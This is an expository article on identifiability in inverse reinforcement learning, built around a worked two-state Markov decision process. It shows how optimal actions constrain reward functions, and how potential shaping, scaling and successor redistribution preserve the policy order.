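# Can the Optimal Policy Alone Identify a Reward Function?

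## Rewards, optimal policies and what it means to identify a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the agent can take, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken the inverse problem to the study of revealed preferences in economics, and mention uses that range from understanding animal behaviour to engineering tasks for which it is very hard to write a good reward by hand. However, an agent can have different reasons for doing the same thing, and an observer who sees only its behaviour may be unable to tell which reason it had.

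Control theorists studied this question in the 1960s, before it had its current name. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, looked for the criterion functions that lead to a given optimal policy under the known constraints of a control problem. A year later, Kalman (1964) stated the inverse problem of optimal control as finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. (A performance index is a cost to minimise, in effect a reward with its sign reversed.) His analysis covered linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable, and its central theorem gives the condition under which a stable control law is optimal for at least one index.

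Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and in 1998 Stuart Russell observed that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not fix a single answer. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then formulated it using Markov decision processes, as most later work does. They first characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. One of their methods then picks from that set the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it is the analyst's choice and does not follow from the observed behaviour.

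### Markov decision processes

A finite Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a successor state s' with probability τ(s' | s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s'). A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. A discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards.

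A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. J(π) denotes the expected discounted return of policy π from the starting distribution. The policy order ranks all policies, including randomised ones, by J.

Two functions describe the best the agent can do. The optimal value V⋆(s) is the largest expected return available from state s. The optimal Q-function Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally ever after. Each determines the other, through the Bellman equations:

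Q⋆(s, a) = Σ τ(s' | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s') + γ V⋆(s') ], summing over s'

V⋆(s) = the largest Q⋆(s, a) over all actions a

Because γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. The difference A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s) is the advantage, which is never positive. It is zero for an optimal action. For any other action, its absolute value is the return the agent loses by taking that action once and then behaving optimally again.

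A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. This is slightly stricter than maximising J because, as Skalse and Abate note, a policy can maximise J and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits. The two conditions are equivalent when every state has some chance of being the starting state.

The reward may depend on the successor state s', but this dependence matters only when the transition probabilities can change. In a single environment, averaging R(s, a, s') over the successor states gives a simpler reward R(s, a) with the same Q⋆ and the same J for every policy.

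### Two states, two rewards

Suppose an environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, stay and switch. Staying in state 2 gives a reward of 1, staying in state 1 gives a reward of c, and switching from either state gives 0. Let γ = 0.5, and let the agent start in either state with equal probability.

Suppose first that c = 0. An agent that stays in state 2 forever collects a discounted reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Leaving would give no immediate reward and move the agent to state 1, which has a lower value, so V⋆(2) = 2. Switching from state 1 gives no immediate reward but leads to state 2, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Staying in state 1 for one step and then acting optimally is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. So V⋆(1) = 1, and the optimal policy is to switch in state 1 and stay in state 2. Its expected return from the uniform start is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

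Now let c = −2, so that each step of staying in state 1 carries a penalty. An optimal agent still switches in state 1 and stays in state 2. It never incurs the penalty, so the optimal values are still 1 and 2, and the return is still 1.5. Only the entry of Q⋆ for staying in state 1 changes, from 0.5 to −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The advantage of that action falls from −0.5 to −2.5.

The change shows up among the policies that nobody observed:

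| Policy | Return if c = 0 | Return if c = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in state 1, stay in state 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 1 | −1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in state 1, switch in state 2 | 0 | −3 |

An agent that always stays gets 2c if it starts in state 1 and 2 if it starts in state 2, which averages to 1 + c. An agent that always switches gets 0 whatever c is. Always staying therefore earns 1 more than always switching when c = 0, but 1 less when c = −2. The optimal agent takes the same actions in both cases, so an observer watching it cannot tell which of these two policies earns more under the agent's reward.

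### What an observation can reveal

To tell whether this is a defect of the example or of the method for inferring rewards from behaviour, it helps to look only at the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) models any source of data as a function f from rewards to observations, so if the true reward is R, the observer receives f(R). For an observer of optimal behaviour, f is the optimal-action map, which takes a reward and returns the set of all optimal actions in each state. For both c = 0 and c = −2, it returns {switch} in state 1 and {stay} in state 2.

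Even with unlimited data, the observer learns only f(R). The compatible rewards are all rewards R' with f(R') = f(R), since each would have produced the same observation. The function f thus sorts all possible rewards into groups, and the observer learns which group contains the true reward. A learning algorithm can return a single reward from that group, but the choice has to come from the algorithm's own rule or from outside assumptions.

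Real observers have finite records rather than f(R) itself. Cao and colleagues separate the statistical task of estimating a policy from the inverse task of getting from the policy to a reward. If the agent keeps returning to a state, the fraction of visits in which it takes a given action converges to the policy's probability for that action. A strictly optimal agent may not keep returning. In the two-state example, the agent settles in state 2 after at most one move, so a single record, however long, contains at most one choice made in state 1. It also never contains a switch out of state 2, so the observer cannot learn from it where such a switch would lead. Many runs from both starting states solve the first problem, but the second requires knowledge of the environment from some other source.

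When several actions are optimal in a state, an agent may take only one of them, and an observer then cannot know that the others were just as good. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and an agent that breaks ties by switching in state 1 and staying in state 2 behaves exactly like an agent maximising the reward with c = 0. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a rule for choosing among optimal actions ever leaves one out, its output cannot always identify even the set of optimal policies. Their optimal-action map avoids this by including every tied action.

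In the cleanest form of the question, the observer knows the full set of optimal actions in each state, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the discount, and knows that the agent is optimal. The agent has at least two actions, since with one action there is only one policy and nothing to rank. Skalse and Abate say the assumption of optimality is often unrealistic, because people make mistakes and have limited information. But if this observer cannot tell two rewards apart, neither can anyone who knows only part of the same facts.

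Even on these terms, it is easy to construct compatible rewards that are uninformative. One such reward gives the agent 1 for taking the observed action and 0 for anything else. If the observed action in each state is the only optimal one, this reward is always compatible, because following the observed policy earns 1 at every step and each departure earns 0. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reward for the observed action can be any positive number in each state, but this can fail when the agent takes future rewards into account. In the two-state example, suppose switching in state 1 earns 10, staying in state 2 earns 0.1, and all other actions earn 0. The agent then does best by switching back and forth between the states, earning 10 on every other step, so the observed policy is no longer optimal. The construction does work if the reward for the observed action is the same in every state.

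### Comparing sources, and when ambiguity is harmless

The same model allows a comparison between sources of data. Let f and g be two functions of the reward. Skalse and colleagues call f no more ambiguous than g if any two rewards that f fails to separate are also rewards that g fails to separate:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

If this holds in one direction only, f is strictly less ambiguous, and data from f carry more information about the reward. Two sources can also be incomparable, meaning that each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not.

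V⋆(s) is the largest entry of Q⋆ in state s, so anyone who has Q⋆ can compute V⋆. Q⋆ is therefore no more ambiguous than V⋆, and the example shows that it is strictly less ambiguous. The optimal values are 1 and 2 under both values of c, so an observer who knew only V⋆ could not determine c, but could read it from the Q⋆ entry for staying in state 1 if given Q⋆.

No computation on an observation can remove its ambiguity. If two rewards have the same optimal actions, any estimate that depends only on those actions is also the same for both. A noisy agent's behaviour can still distinguish the rewards, because how often it makes each mistake may depend on the reward even when the optimal actions do not. Noisy behaviour is therefore not necessarily less informative than optimal behaviour.

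In this framework, a use of the learned reward is also a function. Let g(R) be what someone wants to compute from the reward R, such as a policy for a robot or a judgment about which of two plans is better. A wrong guess R' does no harm if g(R') = g(R), so the ambiguity of a data source f is harmless for the use g exactly when f is no more ambiguous than g. Whether it matters that the reward is not identifiable therefore depends on both the data source and how the reward will be used.

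### The exact reward, the policy order and the optimal policies

An observer could try to recover the exact reward, meaning every value R(s, a, s'). A weaker aim is to find a reward that is order-equivalent to the true one, meaning that it gives the same ranking of policies in the given environment. The weakest aim is to find a reward that is optimality-equivalent to the true one, meaning that it has the same optimal policies. Order-equivalent rewards are always optimality-equivalent, because the optimal policies are the ones ranked highest. The converse is false, since the rewards with c = 0 and c = −2 have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently.

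Most uses don't need the exact reward, and behaviour in one environment can't determine it. Doubling every reward doubles every return, which leaves the order of policies unchanged. Adding a constant k to every reward also preserves the order, because every policy gains the same k / (1 − γ). Other changes don't affect the returns at all. In the two-state example, switching in state 1 always leads to state 2, so the reward for switching in state 1 and ending up in state 1 belongs to a transition that never happens. Even an observer who knew the return of every policy would have no evidence about whether that reward was 0 or a million. Changing it is an instance of successor redistribution, which changes R(s, a, s') across successor states while keeping its expectation for each state and action. Skalse and Abate show that order-equivalent rewards differ only by successor redistribution, positive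 scaling and potential shaping, a change to the reward that preserves the policy order.

The optimal policies are enough for someone who wants to act well in the same environment and can carry out any policy. The optimal-action map supplies them by construction, and confusing c = 0 with c = −2 then does no harm, because the same behavior is optimal for both. This is why unique identification is often unnecessary, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

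The policy order matters when the best policy is unavailable. For example, an engineer who has watched the optimal agent might have to build a cheaper machine for the same environment, one that cannot sense its state and must repeat a single action forever. The machine should always stay if c = 0 and always switch if c = −2. The optimal agent's behaviour doesn't show which action to choose, and the wrong choice lowers the return by 1 unit in either case.

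Some uses require even more than the policy order in one environment. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so a model built from the old rules forecasts badly under the new conditions. Predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment requires its actual reward, or something close to it. A reward that only reproduces the agent's current behaviour may not be enough. Much the same is true for someone who wants to know a person's motives rather than copy their behaviour.

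The policy order lies between these demands and is the natural standard for testing what an observer can learn from optimal behaviour. It ignores only those features of the reward that make no difference to any choice between policies in the given environment. The two-state example fails this test because its two rewards have the same optimal policies but order the policies differently. Skalse and Abate show by a counting argument that such a pair of rewards exists in every finite environment with at least two actions, except those with a single state and exactly two actions. The optimal-action map has only finitely many possible outputs, but outside that exception there are uncountably many policy orders, so some rewards with different orders must give the same output.

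## Which rewards have the same optimal actions

Ng and Russell described the rewards compatible with an observed policy by a set of linear inequalities. To derive them, suppose the observer knows a policy π that takes a single action π(s) in each state s. Let V^π(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, whether or not π is any good. This value satisfies

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ τ(s' | s, π(s)) V^π(s'), summing over s'

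For a known policy in a known environment, these equations are linear. Their solution, V^π, is a weighted sum of the rewards, in which each weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent collects that reward. Doubling every reward therefore doubles V^π.

Now let the agent depart from π for one step by taking some other action a in state s, and then return to π. The policy is optimal exactly when no such departure raises the return:

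R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s' | s, a) V^π(s') ≤ V^π(s), for every state s and action a

Checking single steps is enough, because if all these inequalities hold, V^π satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal value, which has only one solution. Since V^π is linear in the rewards, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknowns R(s, a). Each state has one inequality for every action that π does not take there, so there are |S|(|A| − 1) in total, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

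Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on the current state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action and cancels, which leaves a comparison between the values of the next states. In matrix form, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

P_π contains the transition probabilities under π, P_a contains those for an agent that takes action a in every state, and R lists the reward for each state. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the value of each state.

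The two-state example needs the version with R(s, a), because staying and switching earn different amounts in the same state. The observed policy switches in state 1 and stays in state 2. With γ = 0.5, its values are V^π(2) = 2R(2, stay) and V^π(1) = R(1, switch) + R(2, stay). Substituting these gives two inequalities:

R(1, stay) ≤ ½ R(1, switch) + ½ R(2, stay)

R(2, switch) ≤ 1½ R(2, stay) − ½ R(1, switch)

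With the example's rewards, the first inequality becomes c ≤ 0.5 and the second becomes 0 ≤ 1.5, which is always true. An observer who already knows the other three rewards therefore learns only that c is at most 0.5.

The all-zero reward satisfies these inequalities in every environment and for every policy. Neither side contains a constant term, so if all rewards are zero, each inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0.

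The optimal-action map rules out this solution in most cases, because an observer who knows every optimal action also knows which actions are suboptimal. The inequality is then strict for each suboptimal action and an equality for each optimal one. But multiplying a compatible reward by one millionth gives another compatible reward, so the observer still cannot distinguish an agent that cares a lot about its choices from one that is almost indifferent.

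### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The strict inequalities always have a solution, such as the reward that is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other. A similar reward allows ties. If the reward is 1 for every action in a chosen non-empty set in each state and 0 for the rest, exactly the chosen actions are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) credits Leike and colleagues (2018) with showing that any behaviour is optimal for some reward when both can depend on the agent's history. The paper gives a similar construction for policies and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. So no pattern of actions can refute the assumption that an agent is optimal for some reward. For example, a robot that repeatedly drives into a wall is optimal for a reward that favours doing so.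 Testing the assumption requires restricting the possible rewards beforehand.

This freedom does not extend to the whole policy order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues also cite work by Abel and colleagues (2021) showing that no reward of this kind can produce certain orderings of policies. The two-state example has such an ordering. Suppose a reward ranked "switch in 1, stay in 2" and "stay in 1, switch in 2" above both always staying and always switching. These last two policies each differ from "switch in 1, stay in 2" in only one state. Since both are worse, changing that policy's action in a single state never helps, so it is the only optimal policy. By the same argument, "stay in 1, switch in 2" is also the only optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

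So a policy order has some internal structure, but its top does not determine the rest, as the rewards with c = 0 and c = −2 show. To see how much of the order the top leaves undetermined, it helps to remove the differences between rewards that don't affect the order.

### Changes that preserve the policy order

Positive scaling multiplies every return by the same number, and successor redistribution leaves every expected return unchanged. For example, suppose that switching in state 1 succeeded only 80% of the time and otherwise left the agent where it was. Adding 1 to the reward for a successful switch and subtracting 4 from the reward for a failed one would change the returns of individual runs but not the expected return of any policy, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

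Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and replaces the reward by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

As Skalse and Abate recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies for all transition probabilities and starting distributions. The proof is short, and it covers the whole policy order. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

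[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero because Φ takes finitely many values. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does after the start. Averaged over the starting distribution, this change is the same for every policy's expected return J, so the policies' order stays the same.

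The same calculation shows that Q⋆(s, a) and V⋆(s) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. Adding a constant k to all rewards is a special case, with Φ equal to −k / (1 − γ) in every state.

In the two-state example with c = 0, let Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2:

| State and action | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward | Advantage under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
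| 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, switch | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The original reward gives the agent a positive reward for each step it stays in state 2. The new one rewards it for arriving in state 2, gives it nothing for staying there, and penalizes it for leaving. The optimal values change from 1 and 2 to 1 and 0. But the average of Φ over the two starting states is 1, so the returns of the four policies in the earlier table each fall by 1, from 1.5, 1, 0 and 0 to 0.5, 0, −1 and −1.

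Skalse and Abate also prove a converse. If the returns of two rewards differ by a constant on every run from some state, including runs the environment does not allow, then the rewards differ by potential shaping.

### When two rewards are order-equivalent

The arguments above prove that scaling, redistribution and shaping preserve the policy order. Skalse and Abate also prove the harder half of the equivalence, that nothing else does.

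Their proof starts from the fact that J(π) is linear in the expected discounted number of times π takes each action in each state. Write these visit counts as η^π(s, a), so that

J(π) = Σ η^π(s, a) R(s, a), summing over all states and actions

The visit counts of all policies, including randomised ones, form a solid shape with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Each reward defines a linear function on this shape. If two of these functions rank all its points the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling the reward accounts for the multiple, and shaping can supply the constant. The only other changes to consider are those that leave every policy's return the same. Skalse and Abate count the dimensions of the set of such changes. Redistribution and shaping with an average potential of zero together provide the same number, so no other change leaves every return the same.

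None of these changes depends on the starting distribution. So if all states are reachable, two rewards that order policies the same way from one starting distribution also do so from every other.

Randomised policies are essential to the result. With c = −3, the example's four deterministic policies rank the same as with c = −2: switching in state 1 and staying in state 2 is best, followed by always switching, then always staying, then staying in state 1 and switching in state 2. But the two rewards are not order-equivalent, because the ranking changes when randomised policies are included. A policy that always stays in state 2 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.7 is better than always switching if c = −2 but worse if c = −3. Its return is about 0.15 in the first case and about −0.38 in the second, while always switching returns 0 in both.

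A particular choice of potential gives a simpler test for order-equivalence. If Φ is the optimal value function V⋆ itself, the expected reward after shaping is

R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s' | s, a) V⋆(s') − V⋆(s) = A⋆(s, a)

Shaping has turned the reward into its own advantage function. Since it has also lowered every J(π) by the optimal return J⋆, the return of any policy under the original reward is

J(π) = J⋆ + Σ η^π(s, a) A⋆(s, a)

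A policy's return is the best possible return minus the loss from each mistake, weighted by how often the policy makes it. In the two-state example, always staying averages one discounted stay in state 1, so it loses 0.5 if c = 0 and 2.5 if c = −2. This lowers its return from 1.5 to 1 or −1, respectively. Always switching averages one discounted departure from state 2 and loses 1.5 in both cases.

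Two rewards are therefore order-equivalent exactly when the advantages of one are a positive multiple of the advantages of the other. The suboptimal actions have advantages −0.5 and −1.5 if c = 0, but −2.5 and −1.5 if c = −2, so no single multiplier turns one pair into the other.

### When two rewards are optimality-equivalent

The corresponding condition for optimal policies is much looser. Skalse and Abate say that R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function ψ of states such that

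Σ τ(s' | s, a) · [ R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s') ] ≤ ψ(s), for every state s and action a

with equality if and only if a is optimal in s under R₁. They prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when such a transformation links them.

Every state has at least one optimal action, so the maximum of the inequality's left-hand side over all actions is ψ(s). This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value function V⋆ of R₂. The equality condition then makes the same actions optimal under both rewards. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the condition.

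Read in the other direction, the theorem gives a recipe for constructing every compatible reward. Choose any number ψ(s) as the value of each state, and any positive loss ℓ(s, a) for each action that should be suboptimal. Set the loss of each optimal action to zero. Then let

R₂(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ τ(s' | s, a) ψ(s') − ℓ(s, a)

The original reward R₁ enters this recipe only through its set of optimal actions.

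For example, let state 1 have a value of 3 and state 2 a value of 0. Let the penalty be 1 for staying in state 1 and 4 for switching out of state 2. The recipe gives rewards of 0.5 for staying in state 1, 3 for switching out of it, 0 for staying in state 2 and −5.5 for switching out of it. An agent with this reward moves to state 2 and stays there, just like the agent with c = 0. Its optimal return is higher from state 1, even though one might infer from its behaviour that state 2 is the better place to be. Starting in state 1 lets it collect the 3 for switching, and going back to collect it again would lower its return.

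Scaling, redistribution and shaping are all special cases of optimality-preserving transformations, which in general can change the advantages. In a supporting proof about composing and reversing these transformations, Skalse and Abate state that the advantages stay equal. The losses of 1 and 4 show that this is a slip, but the proof only requires the optimal actions to stay the same.

### The cone of compatible rewards

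The recipe separates a compatible reward into the state values ψ, the losses, and any difference between R(s, a, s') and its expectation R(s, a). Potential shaping can change the value of each state by any amount without affecting the advantages, and successor redistribution accounts for the difference between R(s, a, s') and R(s, a). Two rewards with the same losses therefore differ only by shaping and redistribution, since each differs in this way from their common advantage function.

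Let k be the number of suboptimal state-action pairs in the observed pattern. Up to shaping and redistribution, a compatible reward is a list of k positive losses, one for each of these pairs, and every such list occurs. With k = 2, these lists fill a quadrant of the plane without its edges. In general, they form an open convex cone with k dimensions. The cone contains every positive multiple of each of its points and every point between any two of them, and a small enough change to the losses never leaves it.

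A ray is a half-line from the tip of the cone through another of its points. Two rewards are order-equivalent exactly when they lie on the same ray, in which case their losses are proportional. Each of the finitely many patterns of optimal actions has its own cone, so observing the optimal actions identifies the cone but gives no information about which of its rays the reward lies on.

The numbers in R(s, a, s') can be accounted for as follows when each state has a single optimal action, so that k = |S|(|A| − 1):

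| Part of the reward | Dimensions in general | Two-state example | 10 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor redistribution | \|S\|\|A\|(\|S\| − 1) | 4 | 360 |
| Potential shaping | \|S\| | 2 | 10 |
| Losses from suboptimal actions | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) | 2 | 30 |
| All of R(s, a, s') | \|S\|²\|A\| | 8 | 400 |

Most of the ambiguity in the full reward is therefore harmless when comparing policies in the same environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, 370 of the 400 dimensions have no effect on the policy order, and one more only sets the scale. The remaining 29 affect the order, but knowing the optimal actions does not determine any of them.

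For any discount factor γ and any c below γ, the optimal values are γ / (1 − γ) in state 1 and 1 / (1 − γ) in state 2. The advantage of staying in state 1 is c − γ, and the advantage of switching out of state 2 is −(1 + γ). With γ = 0.5, the losses from these two actions are 0.5 − c and 1.5.

As c falls from 0.5 towards minus infinity, the ratio of these losses rises from zero to infinity, taking every positive value exactly once, so the example passes through every ray in the cone. Any reward compatible with the observed pattern in this environment is therefore order-equivalent to the example for exactly one value of c, and that value is all that optimal behaviour leaves undetermined about the policy order. The unusual reward above, which makes state 1 more valuable than state 2, has losses of 1 and 4 and corresponds to c = 0.125.

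At c = 0.5, the loss from staying in state 1 reaches zero, so both actions are optimal there. The observer then sees a different pattern of optimal actions, whose cone is one edge of the old quadrant. Beyond 0.5, staying is the only optimal action in state 1. Ng and Russell's weak inequalities include the quadrant's edges and its tip, where all policies have the same return, so the all-zero reward is always among their solutions.

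### What changes when the observer sees only trajectories

Recordings of an agent don't directly show what it would choose in states it never enters. The 2023 paper by Skalse and colleagues analyses the best possible case, in which the observer knows the full probability distribution of the agent's trajectories and the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. The observer then knows which actions are optimal in every state the agent visits, but not in the others.

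The condition for a compatible reward is almost the same as before. There must be a function ψ that satisfies the inequality of the optimality-preserving transformation in all states. Equality must hold for exactly the observed actions in visited states, but it may hold for any non-empty set of actions in each unvisited state.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example always starts in state 2. It stays there forever, so state 1 never appears in the recordings. As before, staying is worth 2. If the agent left, it would get nothing for the switch and could then either return or stay in state 1. When c is above 0.5, staying in state 1 is better and is worth 2c, which is c when discounted back one step to state 2. The agent therefore prefers to stay in state 2 as long as c is below 2. At c = 2 it would be indifferent and would sometimes leave, so state 1 would appear in the recordings.

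So the upper limit on c rises from 0.5 to 2. In general, the compatible rewards for these recordings satisfy

R(2, switch) + R(1, stay) < 2R(2, stay)

R(2, switch) + ½ R(1, switch) < 1½ R(2, stay)

The condition on leaving state 2 and coming straight back is the same as in the earlier list. A weaker condition replaces the direct comparison of the two actions in state 1: leaving state 2 to stay in state 1 must be no better than staying in state 2.

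Even this limit on c can change if the reward for leaving state 2 is also unknown. Staying in state 1 could give a reward of 100 per step, provided that the reward for switching out of state 2 was below -98. More generally, Skalse and colleagues explain that rewards in unvisited states can take almost any value, but the rewards on the way out of the visited states may have to compensate so that leaving does not become optimal. If no policy can reach a state, its rewards can take any value.

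Compatible rewards may now have different optimal policies. Both c = 0 and c = 1 fit an agent that starts in state 2 and never leaves. If the true value of c is 1 and someone uses the reward with c = 0 to program a machine that starts in state 1, the machine will switch and get a return of 1 instead of the 2 it would have got by staying. Recordings from both starting states would prevent this mistake, because they would show an agent with c = 1 staying in state 1.

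## When optimal actions do tell rewards apart

Many rewards that rank policies differently have the same optimal actions, but not all do. An observer can always distinguish two rewards that have different optimal policies, because the optimal-action map must return different sets for them in at least one state.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, the optimal action in state 1 differs between c = 0.3 and c = 0.8. Staying there forever is worth 0.6 if c = 0.3 and 1.6 if c = 0.8. Switching is worth 1 in both cases, so the agent switches in the first and stays in the second.

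Whether two rewards have the same optimal actions depends little on how similar the rewards are. The rewards with c = 0.499 and c = 0.501 give every policy almost the same return, but they have different optimal actions because the boundary lies between them. The rewards with c = 0 and c = −1000 have the same optimal actions, although staying in state 1 is a small mistake under the first and a very large one under the second.

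### When the pattern reveals the policy order

In a few cases, the optimal actions also determine how all other policies rank. Skalse and Abate mention two. If an environment has one state and three actions, and two actions tie for best, a policy is better the less often it takes the third. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies have the same return.

If every state is reachable, a general rule follows from the cone of compatible rewards. It is derived from Skalse and Abate's results but is not a published theorem. Let k again be the number of suboptimal state-action pairs in the observed pattern.

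If k = 0, no action ever loses anything, so all policies tie. If k = 1, there is a single loss ℓ, from taking some action a in some state s, and the return of any policy is

J(π) = J⋆ − ℓ · η^π(s, a)

The observer doesn't know ℓ, but ℓ is positive, so policies with a lower discounted count of that one action rank higher. If k is 2 or more, the observer can double one loss in any compatible reward and leave the others unchanged. The new reward is also compatible, because any list of positive losses is compatible. But its losses are not proportional to the original ones, so the two rewards order policies differently. The optimal actions therefore reveal the policy order exactly when at most one state-action pair is suboptimal.

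The two-state example satisfies this condition at c = 0.5. Both actions are then optimal in state 1, and the only mistake is to switch out of state 2. An observer who sees this pattern can rank all policies by their average discounted number of departures from state 2. Always staying has 0 departures and a return of 1.5, as does switching in state 1 and staying in state 2. Staying in state 1 and switching in state 2 has 0.5 departures and a return of 0.75, and always switching has 1 departure and a return of 0.

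Up to scaling, shaping and redistribution, every reward with k = 1 gives −1 for one action in one state and 0 for everything else. An optimal agent avoids that action in that state and is otherwise indifferent between actions.

One pattern has no suboptimal pair, and |S||A| patterns have exactly one, which makes 1 + |S||A| patterns that reveal the order. The optimal actions in a state can be any non-empty set of the |A| actions, so there are (2^|A| − 1)^|S| patterns in all. The share that reveals the order falls quickly as the environment grows:

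| Environment | Patterns that reveal the order | All patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state, 2 actions | 3 | 3 |
| 1 state, 3 actions | 4 | 7 |
| 2 states, 2 actions | 5 | 9 |
| 10 states, 4 actions | 41 | 15¹⁰, about 577 billion |

All of these patterns need ties between optimal actions, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. Without ties, k = |S|(|A| − 1), which is greater than 1 in any larger environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, at least 39 of the 40 state-action pairs would have to be optimal.

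Almost no reward has so many ties. In that environment, the rewards with k ≤ 1 fill at most 371 of the 400 dimensions, 370 for shaping and redistribution and one for the single loss. A reward drawn from any continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of being one of them. Handwritten rewards in round numbers have more ties, for instance between two equally long routes to a goal, but a few ties are not enough to make k ≤ 1.

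### What assumptions about the reward add

An observer who already knows something about the reward can narrow it down further. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards with the same optimal actions create no ambiguity if the observer has already ruled one of them out. If there is only one candidate to begin with, the observer doesn't need any data.

An observer with a finite list of candidate rewards can identify each one only if their optimal-action sets all differ. Suppose the observer knows that c is 0, 0.3 or 0.8. If the agent stays in state 1, c must be 0.8. If the agent switches, c could be 0 or 0.3, and more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

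In this example, no list of more than five values of c can have a different pattern of optimal actions for each value. The optimal actions change only at c = 0.5 and c = 2, and above 2 it is optimal to leave state 2 and stay in state 1. This gives five patterns, counting the ties at 0.5 and 2.

Even a family of very sparse rewards can contain two with the same optimal actions. Suppose the observer knows that the agent receives a reward or a penalty for exactly one of the four moves. There are eight possibilities if we ignore the size of the payoff. Each of the four penalties produces a different set of optimal moves, because it makes only the penalized move suboptimal. The rewards for staying in state 1 and for staying in state 2 also each produce a unique set. But the rewards for leaving state 1 and for leaving state 2 both produce an agent that switches forever. If the payoff is 1 for leaving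 state 1, staying there once loses 2/3 and staying in state 2 once loses 1/3. If the payoff is for leaving state 2, the losses are swapped, so the two rewards order policies differently.

When rewards depend only on the current state, as in Ng and Russell's analysis, whether the optimal actions identify the order of policies can depend on the size of the environment. With two states, let x and y be the rewards for each step in states 1 and 2. Subtracting x from both leaves the order of policies unchanged, so only the sign of y − x matters. If y is larger, the agent goes to state 2 and stays there. If x is larger, it goes to state 1 and stays there. If they are equal, all actions tie. These are the only three possible orders, and each has a different set of optimal actions, so the optimal actions identify the order completely.

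With three states this is no longer true. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any state, and the states earn 0, x and 1, with x between 0 and 1. The agent always moves to the third state, whatever x is. Moving to the first state instead lowers its return by γ, and moving to the second lowers it by γ(1 − x). The ratio of these losses depends on x, which we cannot infer from the agent's behaviour.

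Both cases are examples of a reward built from known features. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that the reward is a weighted sum

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_d φ_d(s, a)

in which the observer knows the features φ but not the weights w. In a state-only reward, there is one feature for each state. What matters is how many independent directions of the weights affect the policy order, after leaving out combinations that only add a constant or reshape the reward. If there is one such direction, the observer can identify the order, since a positive weight gives one order, a negative weight reverses it and a zero weight makes all policies tie. If there are two or more, the weights can produce infinitely many orders, and the finite number of patterns must confuse some of them. The two-state example has two features, staying in state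 2 and staying in state 1, and c is the ratio of their weights.

A policy's return is the sum of its expected discounted feature totals, each multiplied by its reward weight, so a policy with the same totals as the expert has the same return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this to produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

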